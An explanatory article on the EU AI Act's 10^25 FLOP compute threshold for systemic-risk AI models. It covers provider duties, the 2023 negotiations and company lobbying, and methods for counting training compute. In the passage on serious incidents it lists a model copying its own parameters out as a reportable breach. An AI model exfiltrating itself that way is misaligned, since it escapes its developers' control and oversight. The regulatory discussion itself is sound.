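# Industry positions on the EU AI Act's compute threshold for systemic-risk models

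## What the 10^25 FLOP presumption does

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its articles concern AI systems in particular uses, such as hiring or policing, but its fifth chapter covers general-purpose AI models. These large models, which one company trains and many others build into products, are behind chatbots, coding assistants and image generators. All makers of general-purpose models have documentation and copyright duties, and makers of a smaller group, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", also have testing and security duties. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces these duties through its AI Office.

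The boundary between the tiers depends largely on how much compute was used to train a model. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has the capabilities that put it in the stricter tier. AI companies have disputed where this threshold should be set and whether a compute threshold is the right test.

### Floating-point operations and general-purpose models

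A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step on numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. The *Article 3* page of the European Commission's online edition of the Act gives the legal definition, which covers any mathematical operation or assignment involving such numbers. Engineers use a near-identical abbreviation for operations per second, a measure of chip speed, but here FLOP always refers to a count. The number 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to produce a model, though companies and regulators have disagreed about which operations to include.

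The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain why training compute is used as the measure. Compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one figure, which a developer can estimate fairly easily. It is typically proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) multiplied by the number of training examples, so a model ten times larger that learns from ten times as much data needs about a hundred times the compute. In the same passage, the Commission concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy" for how general and capable a model is. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, but the Commission has said that it will base its enforcement on them.

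The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into many different products. Models that a company uses only for research or prototyping fall outside the definition until they reach the market. These criteria give developers nothing to measure, so the Commission added a rule of thumb that treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text prompts. 10^23 FLOP is roughly the compute needed to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset, and it is a hundredth of the threshold for systemic risk.

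The lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, is only a rough guide to whether a model is general-purpose. In one of the European Commission's examples, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, because it does one narrow job. Chess engines and weather models are excluded too. An unusually versatile model below 10^23 can still count as general-purpose. The Commission changed the figure after a public consultation in spring 2025, when it decided that several small models among its reference examples came from universities and research non-profits and did not represent what the Act was meant to cover. It could do that by rewriting its own guidance, whereas changing the 10^25 figure takes a formal legal act because that figure is in the law itself.

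### Article 51, in order

The first paragraph of Article 51, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, sets out two ways a general-purpose model can qualify as a systemic-risk model.

Point (a) covers any model with "high impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard is relative, so it rises as the most advanced models improve. The Commission's guidelines state explicitly that the term does not refer to a fixed level of capability. Under point (a), the evaluation should use "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks" (benchmarks are fixed sets of scored tasks), but the article does not name a benchmark or set a score.

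Point (b) covers models that the Commission designates, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The model must have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those in point (a). An annex lists the criteria, which include test results, the number of users and the model's access to tools. The Commission can therefore place a model trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP in the stricter tier.

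Paragraph 2 supplies the number that point (a) lacks. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when the cumulative compute used to train it is greater than 10^25 FLOP. This shifts the burden of proof to the developer. The Commission would otherwise need to show that a model matches the most advanced models before the heavier duties applied. Under the presumption, the developer's own calculation of training compute is enough, and a developer that disagrees has to persuade the Commission that its model is an exception.

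The rule uses compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that can spread at scale along the value chain. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. Nobody has to show that a particular model has caused such harm or is likely to. The European Commission sometimes writes that models above the threshold are presumed to pose systemic risk. The law presumes only that they have high-impact capabilities, so a company can contest its classification by arguing that its model is less capable than the leading ones, despite the compute used to train it.

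The standard for high-impact capabilities rises with the state of the art, but the 10^25 threshold stays fixed until amended. If leading developers train with ever more compute, models well behind the frontier will exceed the threshold, and if training methods become more efficient, a model could reach the frontier without exceeding it. To address this, paragraph 3 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds, and to add benchmarks and indicators, when necessary to keep up with changes such as better algorithms or hardware. Much of the companies' case against the rule is based on this mismatch between the standard and the threshold.

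The presumption also leaves the status of models below the threshold less clear than it looks. Read literally, point (a) applies to any model with frontier capabilities, whatever its training compute, and the Commission says that the duties begin as soon as a model meets the condition. But the duty to notify the Commission needs a concrete trigger, and the guidelines recognise only two until the Commission adds benchmarks or changes the thresholds: exceeding 10^25 FLOP, and making a sufficiently large modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. For most purposes, the compute figure is therefore the test, and a developer that trained a very capable model with, say, 8 × 10^24 FLOP could be in the stricter tier under the literal reading without any measurable event to indicate it.

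### What crossing the line costs

The duties fall on the provider, meaning the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A free download counts as placing on the market, and it makes no difference whether the company is in Paris or San Francisco. The European Commission's *Article 53* page has the basic duties, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out the additional ones. Side by side they look like this:

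| Duty | General-purpose model | Open-source general-purpose model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office, on request | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for providers based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
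| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notification to the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Reporting of serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | No | No | Yes |

The duties in the upper half are mostly paperwork. A provider can meet them by keeping documents up to date, though this takes effort, and the copyright policy and training summary touch on matters that companies would often rather keep quiet. The duties in the lower half require a standing safety operation.

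A provider's first duty is to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will cross it. Large training runs need planning and an advance allocation of computing power, so the Commission expects providers to estimate the total before the main run starts. A company that plans a run of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has to notify the Commission based on the plan, which can be before the model exists. It must give the estimate to two significant figures and describe how it calculated the figure. A company whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking its compute use during and after training, in case later work on the model raises the total above the threshold.

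Evaluation means testing the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools. As part of this, the provider must carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous or forbidden behaviour. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level and their sources, whether in the model's development, release or use. The Commission interprets these duties as applying throughout the model's life, from the start of the main training run. Further development by the same provider counts as part of the same model, so the duties continue to apply after an update.

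The AI Office uses the Act's list of incidents for AI systems: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. It adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's parameters and a model copying its own parameters out.

Crossing the threshold adds the most duties for open-source developers. By the table's count, a company outside the EU goes from five duties to ten if its model is closed, and from two to ten if its model is open-source, because it loses the open-source exemption when it takes on the new duties. The exemption is narrower than the everyday use of "open" suggests. The licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without payment, and the provider must publish the parameters together with information on the model's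 architecture and use. The European Commission does not accept licences that restrict a model to research, or that require a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of monthly users. A developer with such a licence already has the full documentation duties below 10^25 FLOP, so crossing the threshold adds fewer new ones.

### Dates, fines and the Code of Practice

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page. During the first year, the duties were legally binding and the Commission could rule on which models belonged in the stricter tier, but it could not enforce the duties. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a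 provider to reduce risks or recall the model from the market.

The Commission can also fine providers for intentional or negligent infringements. Its *Article 101* page gives the ceiling as 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million ceiling applies to providers with turnover below €500 million, and it could exceed a year's sales for a young company with little revenue. The ceiling is the same in both tiers, but providers have more duties to comply with above 10^25 FLOP. Whether a provider has met one of these added duties, such as adequate mitigation of risk, is far more open to argument than whether it has a copyright policy.

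The main way for providers to show that they comply is the Code of Practice, a voluntary document of July 2025 that turns the Act's general duties into specific measures. Under its safety and security chapter, providers of systemic-risk models write a risk management framework and a report on each model, and send both to the AI Office. A provider that signs can cite the Code as evidence of compliance. The European Commission then focuses on checking whether the provider follows the Code, and may count its commitments in its favour when setting a fine. A provider can decline to sign, or can opt out of a chapter and lose these benefits for that part. It then has to show compliance by other means, such as an analysis of the gaps between its own measures and the Code's, and may face more requests for information and for access to its models. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according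 to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* page.

The Code is also meant to be temporary. Once European standards bodies produce harmonised standards for these duties, providers that follow the standards will have a presumption of conformity, a stronger legal position than the Code can give.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left the compute threshold unchanged. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the separate duties for high-risk AI systems by 12 or 16 months, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes. The list of amendments in the final text from the Council of the EU (2026) skips from Article 50 to Article 56, so the classification rule and the duties attached to it are unchanged. The amendment to Article 56 changes how the Commission assesses codes of practice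 and removes the power, still mentioned in the 2025 guidelines, to approve a code by a legal act and so make it generally valid across the EU. The European Commission's consolidated version of Article 51, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, marks no amendments and still gives the figure in its second paragraph as 10^25.

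## What companies argued while the threshold was negotiated in 2023

The Commission's first proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated uses of AI and had no compute threshold. The Council, where national governments sit, added rules for general-purpose AI systems in December 2022. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for "foundation models", which the Act now calls general-purpose AI models. Parliament, Council and Commission merged these positions into a final text in closed meetings called trilogues. They worked out the compute threshold in the last rounds, between October and December 2023.

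Companies and trade bodies lobbied throughout the negotiations. In their written statements, they mostly criticized having a special tier for powerful models, or using compute to define it, and said little about how high the threshold should be.

### From "very capable" models to 10^25 FLOP

Spain, which then chaired the Council of the EU, described a tiered plan in *Preparation for the trilogue*, a note to national delegations dated 17 October 2023. Providers of all foundation models would have to document and test them. Providers of "very capable" models would also need a system for assessing and reducing risks, and regular adversarial testing, or red-teaming, by outsiders whom the new AI Office had vetted. Similar duties would apply to general-purpose systems used "at scale", meaning by very many users, however capable the underlying model was.

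The presidency defined very capable models as those whose capabilities go beyond the state of the art and may not yet be fully understood. It acknowledged that the tools for predicting or measuring such capabilities did not exist yet, so it suggested training compute as a proxy. The threshold would match the compute expected of the best models due in 2024 and 2025, so that it would cover the most advanced models when the law took effect. The presidency gave no number, and it warned that the proxy came from very recent research on language models alone. The note already included the duty to notify, the chance to argue for an exception and the power to add models below the threshold, much as the law does today.

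The presidency also suggested training data and the number of high-risk applications built on a model as criteria. Regulators could count those applications if their makers had to register the model they used. For systems at scale, the threshold was 10,000 registered business users or 45 million end users, both in square brackets to mark them as provisional. The EU's Digital Services Act uses the same 45 million figure for the largest online platforms, and the legal analysis *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* lists that law among those the final systemic-risk rules were modelled on.

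Compute thresholds had supporters outside the EU institutions too. *AI Act Trilogue*, a position paper by RCG, a group that studies global catastrophic risks, proposed a class of "frontier models", defined at first by compute, with the AI Office issuing the thresholds. The question was still open in Parliament in October, when Dragoș Tudorache, one of its two lead negotiators, told Euronews (2023) that they were "hard at work" on technical criteria for deciding which models to cover.

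On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that included a compute threshold. Developers had to give the federal government information about models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including the results of safety tests. The EU was planning heavier duties. The US threshold was to apply until the Commerce Department set its own criteria. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

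Four weeks after the order, the same figure appeared in the EU talks. On 28 November, the presidency of the Council of the EU proposed presuming that models above 10^26 FLOP had high-impact capabilities, in a second note titled *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023). It had dropped the separate tier for systems at scale but kept the figure of 10,000 business users as a second threshold for models. A provider would have to notify the Commission if its model passed either threshold.

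The final trilogue opened on 6 December, and negotiators settled the rules for these models within its first 22 hours, according to the news agency Agence Europe. They agreed on a threshold of 10^25, a tenth of the figure in the presidency's text.

| Criterion | 17 October note | 28 November text | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Level expected of the best 2024–25 models | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
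| Training data | Possible extra measure | Factor in designation | Factor in designation |
| Users | Separate tier: 10,000 business or 45 million end users | 10,000 business users, a trigger by itself | Factor in designation |

At a press briefing after the deal, a Commission official said negotiators had set the threshold to capture the frontier models of the day, TechCrunch reported in *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*. The official declined to say whether OpenAI's GPT-4 or Google's Gemini was above it, and left companies to work out their own compute totals. Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*, on the same briefing, called it "completely unclear" whom the stricter rules were for.

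The October plan was aimed at models one or two years away, whereas the official was describing models that already existed. A lower threshold fits that change, but this is an inference from the texts, and the negotiators may have had other reasons for abandoning 10^26.

At least one outside expert, Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, thought even 10^25 was too high. Hacker (2023), in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, estimated two days after the deal that only GPT-4, possibly Gemini and one or two other models exceeded it. He wanted the Commission to lower the threshold to 10^24 to include GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard, which he thought already posed systemic risks. He cited a study by The Future Society, a non-profit, that put compliance costs for models of that size at roughly 1% of development costs. The number of models above 10^25 has since grown,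 and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

### Why negotiators used compute anyway

The negotiators used compute because it could be measured and, according to the presidency, capability could not. Providers would also know a model's compute before release, when it has no users to count. This mattered because the October plan required external red-teaming of very capable models before release, so the trigger had to be something providers would know by then. The same point about timing appears in the Act's recitals, which the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes.

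The main academic alternative shows how hard it was to do without a proxy such as compute. On 1 December, researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2023) proposed placing a model in the upper tier once it had a demonstrated impact on society, and suggested counting its paying customers, downstream applications, users or queries. They put no number on any of these because developers disclosed too little about how people used their models, and they accepted that the law might need other measures if nobody had found a workable one by 2025 or 2026.

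### Google's case against compute

The most detailed corporate argument was Google's October 2023 non-paper (an informal position paper), *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. It responded directly to the "very capable" and "at scale" tiers.

Google's first argument was that the FLOP used in training are not directly linked to the risk a model poses. It granted that larger models tended to be more capable, but said this holds only while the architecture, training algorithm and dataset stay the same. Developers constantly change all three, it argued, and better methods can give the same performance for less compute. Its examples were Meta's LLaMA and Mistral 7B, small models that had performed surprisingly well, and "distilled" models, which learn from the behaviour of a larger model instead of from standard datasets. It also cited LoRA,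 a weaker example because it reduces the compute needed to fine-tune an existing model, not to train one from scratch. The section on whether compute tracks capability and risk covers the evidence on the wider claim.

The second argument was a thought experiment in which two developers train models with the same number of FLOP. One checks its data for bias and errors, tests the model continuously for safety and keeps evaluating it after release, while the other does little of this. The first model is much safer despite the identical compute.

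The example shows that compute is not enough to establish whether a model is safe. But the presidency wanted to use compute to decide whose models needed testing, and the careless developer in Google's example is the one that a duty to test and reduce risks would affect. Google's point is therefore a stronger argument against treating the threshold as a measure of risk than against using it to decide which models to scrutinize.

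Google's third objection was that a compute threshold would miss dangerous small models, even if it were updated regularly. The presidency's note already partly addressed this with a power to classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, although using that power depended on someone noticing the model.

Google was just as critical of the other criteria. It argued that user numbers change over time and are known only after release, which is in effect an argument for compute, since compute can be estimated before release. It added that a model with a few users could do great harm if they make decisions in critical sectors, while millions of people might use another for trivial tasks, and that it was unclear how to count users when other companies build the same model into many products. Google considered the size of the training dataset no better, since a model trained on little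 data can still be risky and a developer can fine-tune a model trained on a lot of data towards riskier uses. It also warned that counting high-risk applications could put model providers under two sets of rules and two regulators.

Google wanted performance tests in place of all these. It compared them to the crash tests that regulators use to assess cars, instead of examining how the factory built them. Performance tests measure a model's outputs and account for any safety measures its developer has added. Google said that if the Act had to have an extra tier, these tests should determine which models belonged in it, and voluntary codes should define the tests and the thresholds.

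Google acknowledged weaknesses in this proposal. It described benchmarks and evaluations as "still very nascent" and said that no commonly established ones existed. It also conceded that capability is different from risk, because a less capable model can be more dangerous if someone deploys it in a sensitive area or uses it maliciously, or if its developer releases it in a form that lets others remove the safety filters. By that reasoning, a capability test would also misjudge some models, but Google still thought it was the closest approximation available.

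A crash test works because regulators apply a standard procedure to every type of car. In 2023 no such procedure existed for AI models, and a law that relied on one would have needed developers to test their models before anyone knew which models had to be tested. Under Google's proposal, voluntary codes would have set the thresholds, so companies would have taken part in deciding which of them faced the additional duties. Google also wanted the tests to identify models with materially new capabilities compared with the state of the art, a narrower group than the models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones under the final Act.

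### Mistral and the three governments

Mistral AI, a French start-up founded in 2023, objected to regulating models at all. Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023) reported that at a conference in early October, Mistral co-founder Arthur Mensch compared models to a programming language, which people can use to write malware or ordinary software. He thought the developers of applications were responsible for making them safe. In a November statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, Mensch said, "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage." He argued that governments ban malware but do not regulate the C language in which people write it.

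If that is right, no compute threshold can be justified, including 10^25. But Mistral's first model, with seven billion parameters, was far below either figure under discussion, so the duties proposed for every foundation model would have applied to the company well before those for the top tier. Some supporters of tiers expected them to help such firms. Stanford CRFM quotes Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, who argued that tiers would let competitors to the major AI companies emerge "without onerous restrictions". Hacker, however, thought that Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha could afford basic safety practices and should pay for them.

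France, Germany and Italy took a position close to Mistral's. Agence Europe's *European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock on foundation models* reports that they wanted a code of conduct for foundation models instead of rules in the Act, with no European sanctions at first. Sanctions would follow only after systematic breaches of the code and an analysis of what had gone wrong, according to media reports collected in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct*. A threshold would have had little use under this scheme, since there would have been no binding upper tier for a model to enter. *Miles Apart* (2023), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, judged that the three governments offered even less on these models than the US executive order did.

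Parliament's negotiators were willing to accept a code, but alongside binding rules on testing and cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. An anonymous parliamentary official told the news site Euractiv that the three-country paper was "a declaration of war".

### Trade bodies

The German AI Association (2023), which represents more than 400 mostly small companies, addressed compute more directly than the other trade bodies. In a statement of 30 November, it backed the three governments and repeated its objection to tiers that classify a model's capability by "computational cost and complexity", naming FLOPs as the measure. It called this approach impractical and inflexible, and remained critical of tiers without criteria clear enough to survive changes in technology. It still wanted model developers to have some duties. Many of its members build products on other companies' models,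 so it asked for a defined list of minimum requirements that would get them the documentation they needed.

DigitalEurope, the European digital industry's umbrella group, published a joint statement on 23 November with 32 other associations, including Bitkom, the main German digital trade body. *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023) argued that the concept of a "very capable" or "high-impact" model "cannot be measured and is not future proof", and supported limiting the rules for foundation models to transparency. The presidency had seen the same difficulty with measurement as a reason to use a proxy, but the associations wanted the category dropped because of it.

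Four days later, a group of associations that included the software alliance BSA and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) objected more cautiously. In DOT Europe's *Why Proposed Regulations Miss the Mark on Tech Neutrality and Risk-Based Control* (2023), they complained that the criteria for "highly capable" models were not clearly linked to the risk of the systems built on them. They said any technical measurement should follow a review of the scientific consensus and consultation with industry, academics and civil society.

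Neither these three statements nor Google proposed a different number. Businesses also disagreed with one another. According to Stanford CRFM, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, wanted requirements on foundation models.

### Requests and outcomes

Several of Google's requests match later changes in the text. Google asked negotiators to reject the "at scale" tier, and the tier was gone by 28 November. It opposed mandatory red-teaming by outsiders, citing trade secrets and a shortage of qualified testers. The November text dropped the vetted outside testers, and the final Act requires adversarial testing but does not require outsiders to do it. Google also asked for a code of practice, which the Act provides for.

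These matches do not show that Google caused the changes. The presidency had already proposed a voluntary code in its note of 17 October, and it revised the text in response to national delegations, some of which wanted lighter rules for their own reasons. Reporters largely saw the final deal as a defeat for the lobbying. A TechCrunch article, reposted by AIPressRoom as *EU ‘final’ talks to fix AI rules to run into second day*, reported that lawmakers appeared to have resisted a push led by Mistral to exempt these models completely. Agence Europe thought Parliament's approach had prevailed over the three governments' approach.

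The cut in the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP is also hard to explain as a success for industry, because it could only bring more models into the stricter tier. Google had not asked for that, and none of the three trade-body statements included such a request.

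## How training compute is counted, and what companies wanted left out

The negotiators set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP but didn't write a counting method into the Act's articles. They only outlined one in a recital, an explanatory paragraph at the start of the law. The cumulative total covers activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before release, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Pre-training is the long first run in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Synthetic data is training data generated by AI models, and fine-tuning is later training on smaller, more selective data.

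Developers needed more detail because whether a model near the threshold exceeds it can depend on which compute is counted. The European Commission's AI Office proposed a counting method in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (April 2025), and the Commission published the final version in its guidelines that July.

### Two ways to estimate the total

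A developer can work from its hardware or from the design of its model. The hardware estimate multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

Training compute can be estimated by multiplying the number of chips, the training time in seconds, the peak number of operations a chip can do per second, and utilisation, the share of that peak the chips reach in practice. Utilisation is typically 20% to 60%, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations per second in the usual 16-bit number format. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size does about 6.5 × 10^18 operations per second and passes 10^25 operations after about 18 days.

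The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. Chips can do roughly twice as many operations per second in an 8-bit format, so a developer that switches to it can train a model in about half the time, but the FLOP count stays the same.

The second method needs only the model's size and the amount of training data:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula 6 × P × D, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the words and word fragments a language model processes. Engineers often call this the 6ND formula, using N for parameters. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how the parameter should then change takes about four more.

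Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training compute was 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. The formula leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the training texts. Erben and colleagues included it and got 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 7% more.

Llama is a dense model, which means it uses all its parameters for every token. A dense model with 100 billion parameters would reach the 10^25 threshold after training on about 16.7 trillion tokens (10^25 ÷ (6 × 100 billion)). That is only slightly more text than Meta used, so a developer can cross the threshold with a model a quarter of Llama's size.

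Mixture-of-experts models split their parameters into groups and pass each token through only a few of them, so the calculation counts only the parameters each token uses. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute was 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, more than Llama.

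The AI Office's draft guidelines defined P, the parameter count in the formula for training compute, as the parameters active in each pass. The final guidelines define it as the total number of parameters, but offer the formula only for some dense models. For other designs, developers multiply the number of passes by the operations in each pass, which, like the draft's definition, excludes idle parameters.

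The hardware and model-based methods often give different results. Across 23 estimates, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. A gap that size doesn't affect Llama's status, but a model near the threshold could fall below it by one method (8 × 10^24) and above it by the other (1.1 × 10^25). Erben and colleagues recommended that providers report both figures, that the geometric mean be used to decide whether a model meets the threshold, and that a large gap lead to further questions. The Commission instead lets providers choose any method, as long as the estimate is accurate to within 30% in their best judgement.

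With that margin, a reported total of 8 × 10^24 is compatible with a true total of 1.04 × 10^25. The duty to notify depends on the estimate, so a provider could in good faith report a total below the threshold for a model slightly above it. The figures are also hard to check. Wouter Seinen, a partner at Pinsent Masons, thought it unclear how the Commission planned to audit companies' compute, according to the firm's article on the April draft, *EU moves to clarify AI Act scope for gen-AI*. The Commission can now demand information from providers, but outsiders who doubt a figure usually have neither the chip logs nor the model details.

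### What goes into the sum

As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. It applies the rule to common cases as follows:

| Activity | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and other training that changes the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Yes, including samples the developer discards |
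| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer merges or reuses | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No |
| Training a "teacher" model for distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models that score answers | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Research that improves the model only through what staff learn from it | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

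This full count applies only to the systemic-risk threshold. For the 10^23 rule of thumb, providers count only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters.

Parts of the method match earlier industry advice. In its *Issue Brief* of May 2024, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, recommended leaving out repeated calculations and discarded versions of a model, and treating all levels of precision alike. The brief did not mention synthetic data.

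The rules for counting compute beyond pre-training matter more now than when the EU wrote the Act. Pre-training then made up 90% to 99% of training compute, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, an article by the research group Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind. Developers now use more compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that score well. DeepSeek used this method to turn DeepSeek-V3 into a reasoning model, R1-Zero, with about a fifth of the compute it had used for pre-training. That brings the total to about 3.9 × 10^24, still well below the threshold.

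Generating the attempts can take far more compute than learning from them. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and training on it took about 10^11, some 500 times less. A developer that applied the 6ND formula only to the data its model learned from would miss almost all of this compute. Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to generate the attempts, and the Commission's general rule also supports counting it.

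Distillation is the largest gap in the count. If a developer trains a teacher model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and then uses it to train a smaller model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the smaller model's total leaves out the teacher's training. The developer still has to count the compute the teacher uses to generate any private training data. Epoch AI warns that such totals understate what distilled models can do, and notes that Meta used distillation for the small and mid-sized Llama 4 models. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues for counting teacher models' compute.

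Counting all of a teacher model's training compute would put any small model distilled from a frontier model above 10^25 FLOP, however limited its abilities. A fair figure would include some of that compute, but not all of it, and Erben and colleagues see no reliable way to work out how much of an auxiliary model's training carries over to the model it helps to train.

### Microsoft's objections to the count

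Microsoft responded to the draft in *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a June 2025 paper in the German parliament's lobby register. It accepted compute as an imperfect measure for now, partly because providers would have to track it anyway to calculate their energy use. It also asked for a higher threshold and a capability-based alternative, which later sections cover, and its other complaints were about how training compute is counted.

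One concern was that there was no standard method for measuring training compute, so companies' figures might not be comparable. Microsoft asked the AI Office to accept robust estimates and to support international work on a standard. Erben and colleagues agreed that no standard method existed. The Commission's 30% margin gives companies the flexibility Microsoft wanted but does not make their figures easier to compare.

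Microsoft also wanted the AI Office to drop the requirement to track compute spent on synthetic data. It argued that developers are unlikely to use a whole generated dataset in the final training mix, and that isolating the compute used to generate the part they do use is technically infeasible. The Commission's final rule makes that separation unnecessary. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100.

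Counting the compute used to generate training data works well enough when a company generates the data for a single model. It is harder when several models share a dataset, because the guidelines do not explain how to divide the compute among them. It is also harder when a company buys data from a supplier that does not disclose how the data was made. In both cases, the provider has to estimate the compute and document its assumptions.

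Microsoft's own phi-4 is a useful test of the argument because the company trained this small model on an unusually large share of synthetic data, generated with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimated that generating the data took about 25% as much compute as phi-4's pre-training. If outsiders can make a rough estimate, Microsoft should be able to make a better one, although OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size. Phi-4 is far below the threshold, but the same proportion could put a larger model over it. A developer that used 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP for training and a quarter as much again to generate private synthetic data would reach 1.06 × 10^25.

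Microsoft had stronger support from the Commission's outside experts. Erben and colleagues recommended leaving out the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, because generating the data does not change the model's parameters and other developers can train on it. They also did not want the rules to treat companies that generate their own data differently from those that buy it. But they acknowledged that the recital lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. The Commission can interpret that wording in its guidelines but cannot remove it.

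It did exempt public synthetic data, on the grounds that developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. As worded, the exemption also seems to cover synthetic data that a developer publishes itself, so the developer could subtract the compute used to generate it.

### When fine-tuning creates a new provider

Many companies, known as downstream modifiers, adapt models that others have built. The Commission generally treats a modifier as the provider of a new model if its changes use more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the systemic-risk threshold. For DeepSeek-V3, it is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach this level.

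It chose a relative limit because fine-tuning a larger model on the same data takes proportionally more compute. A fixed limit would cover a modest change to a very large model but miss an extensive change to a small one.

If the original is an ordinary general-purpose model, a modifier that passes the one-third mark only has to document its changes and cover the data it added in its copyright policy and training summary. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the modifier takes on the full systemic-risk duties and has to notify the Commission.

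Companies that modify a model often do not know how much compute went into the original. If they cannot estimate it either, their limit is a third of 10^25 for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for any other. This can give a less informed company a stricter limit. For a closed model trained with as much compute as Llama, the limit would be about 3.3 × 10^24 for a company that could not estimate the total and 1.3 × 10^25 for one that could.

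The April draft had an additional rule for models just below the threshold. If a developer trained a base model with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and a small company fine-tuned it with another 2 × 10^23, about 2% as much, the total would be 1.01 × 10^25. The small company would then have become the provider of a systemic-risk model if it knew the base model's total or could reasonably be expected to know it. The European Commission AI Office reasoned that otherwise nobody would have assessed the resulting model's systemic risks, because the original developer had no duty to do so.

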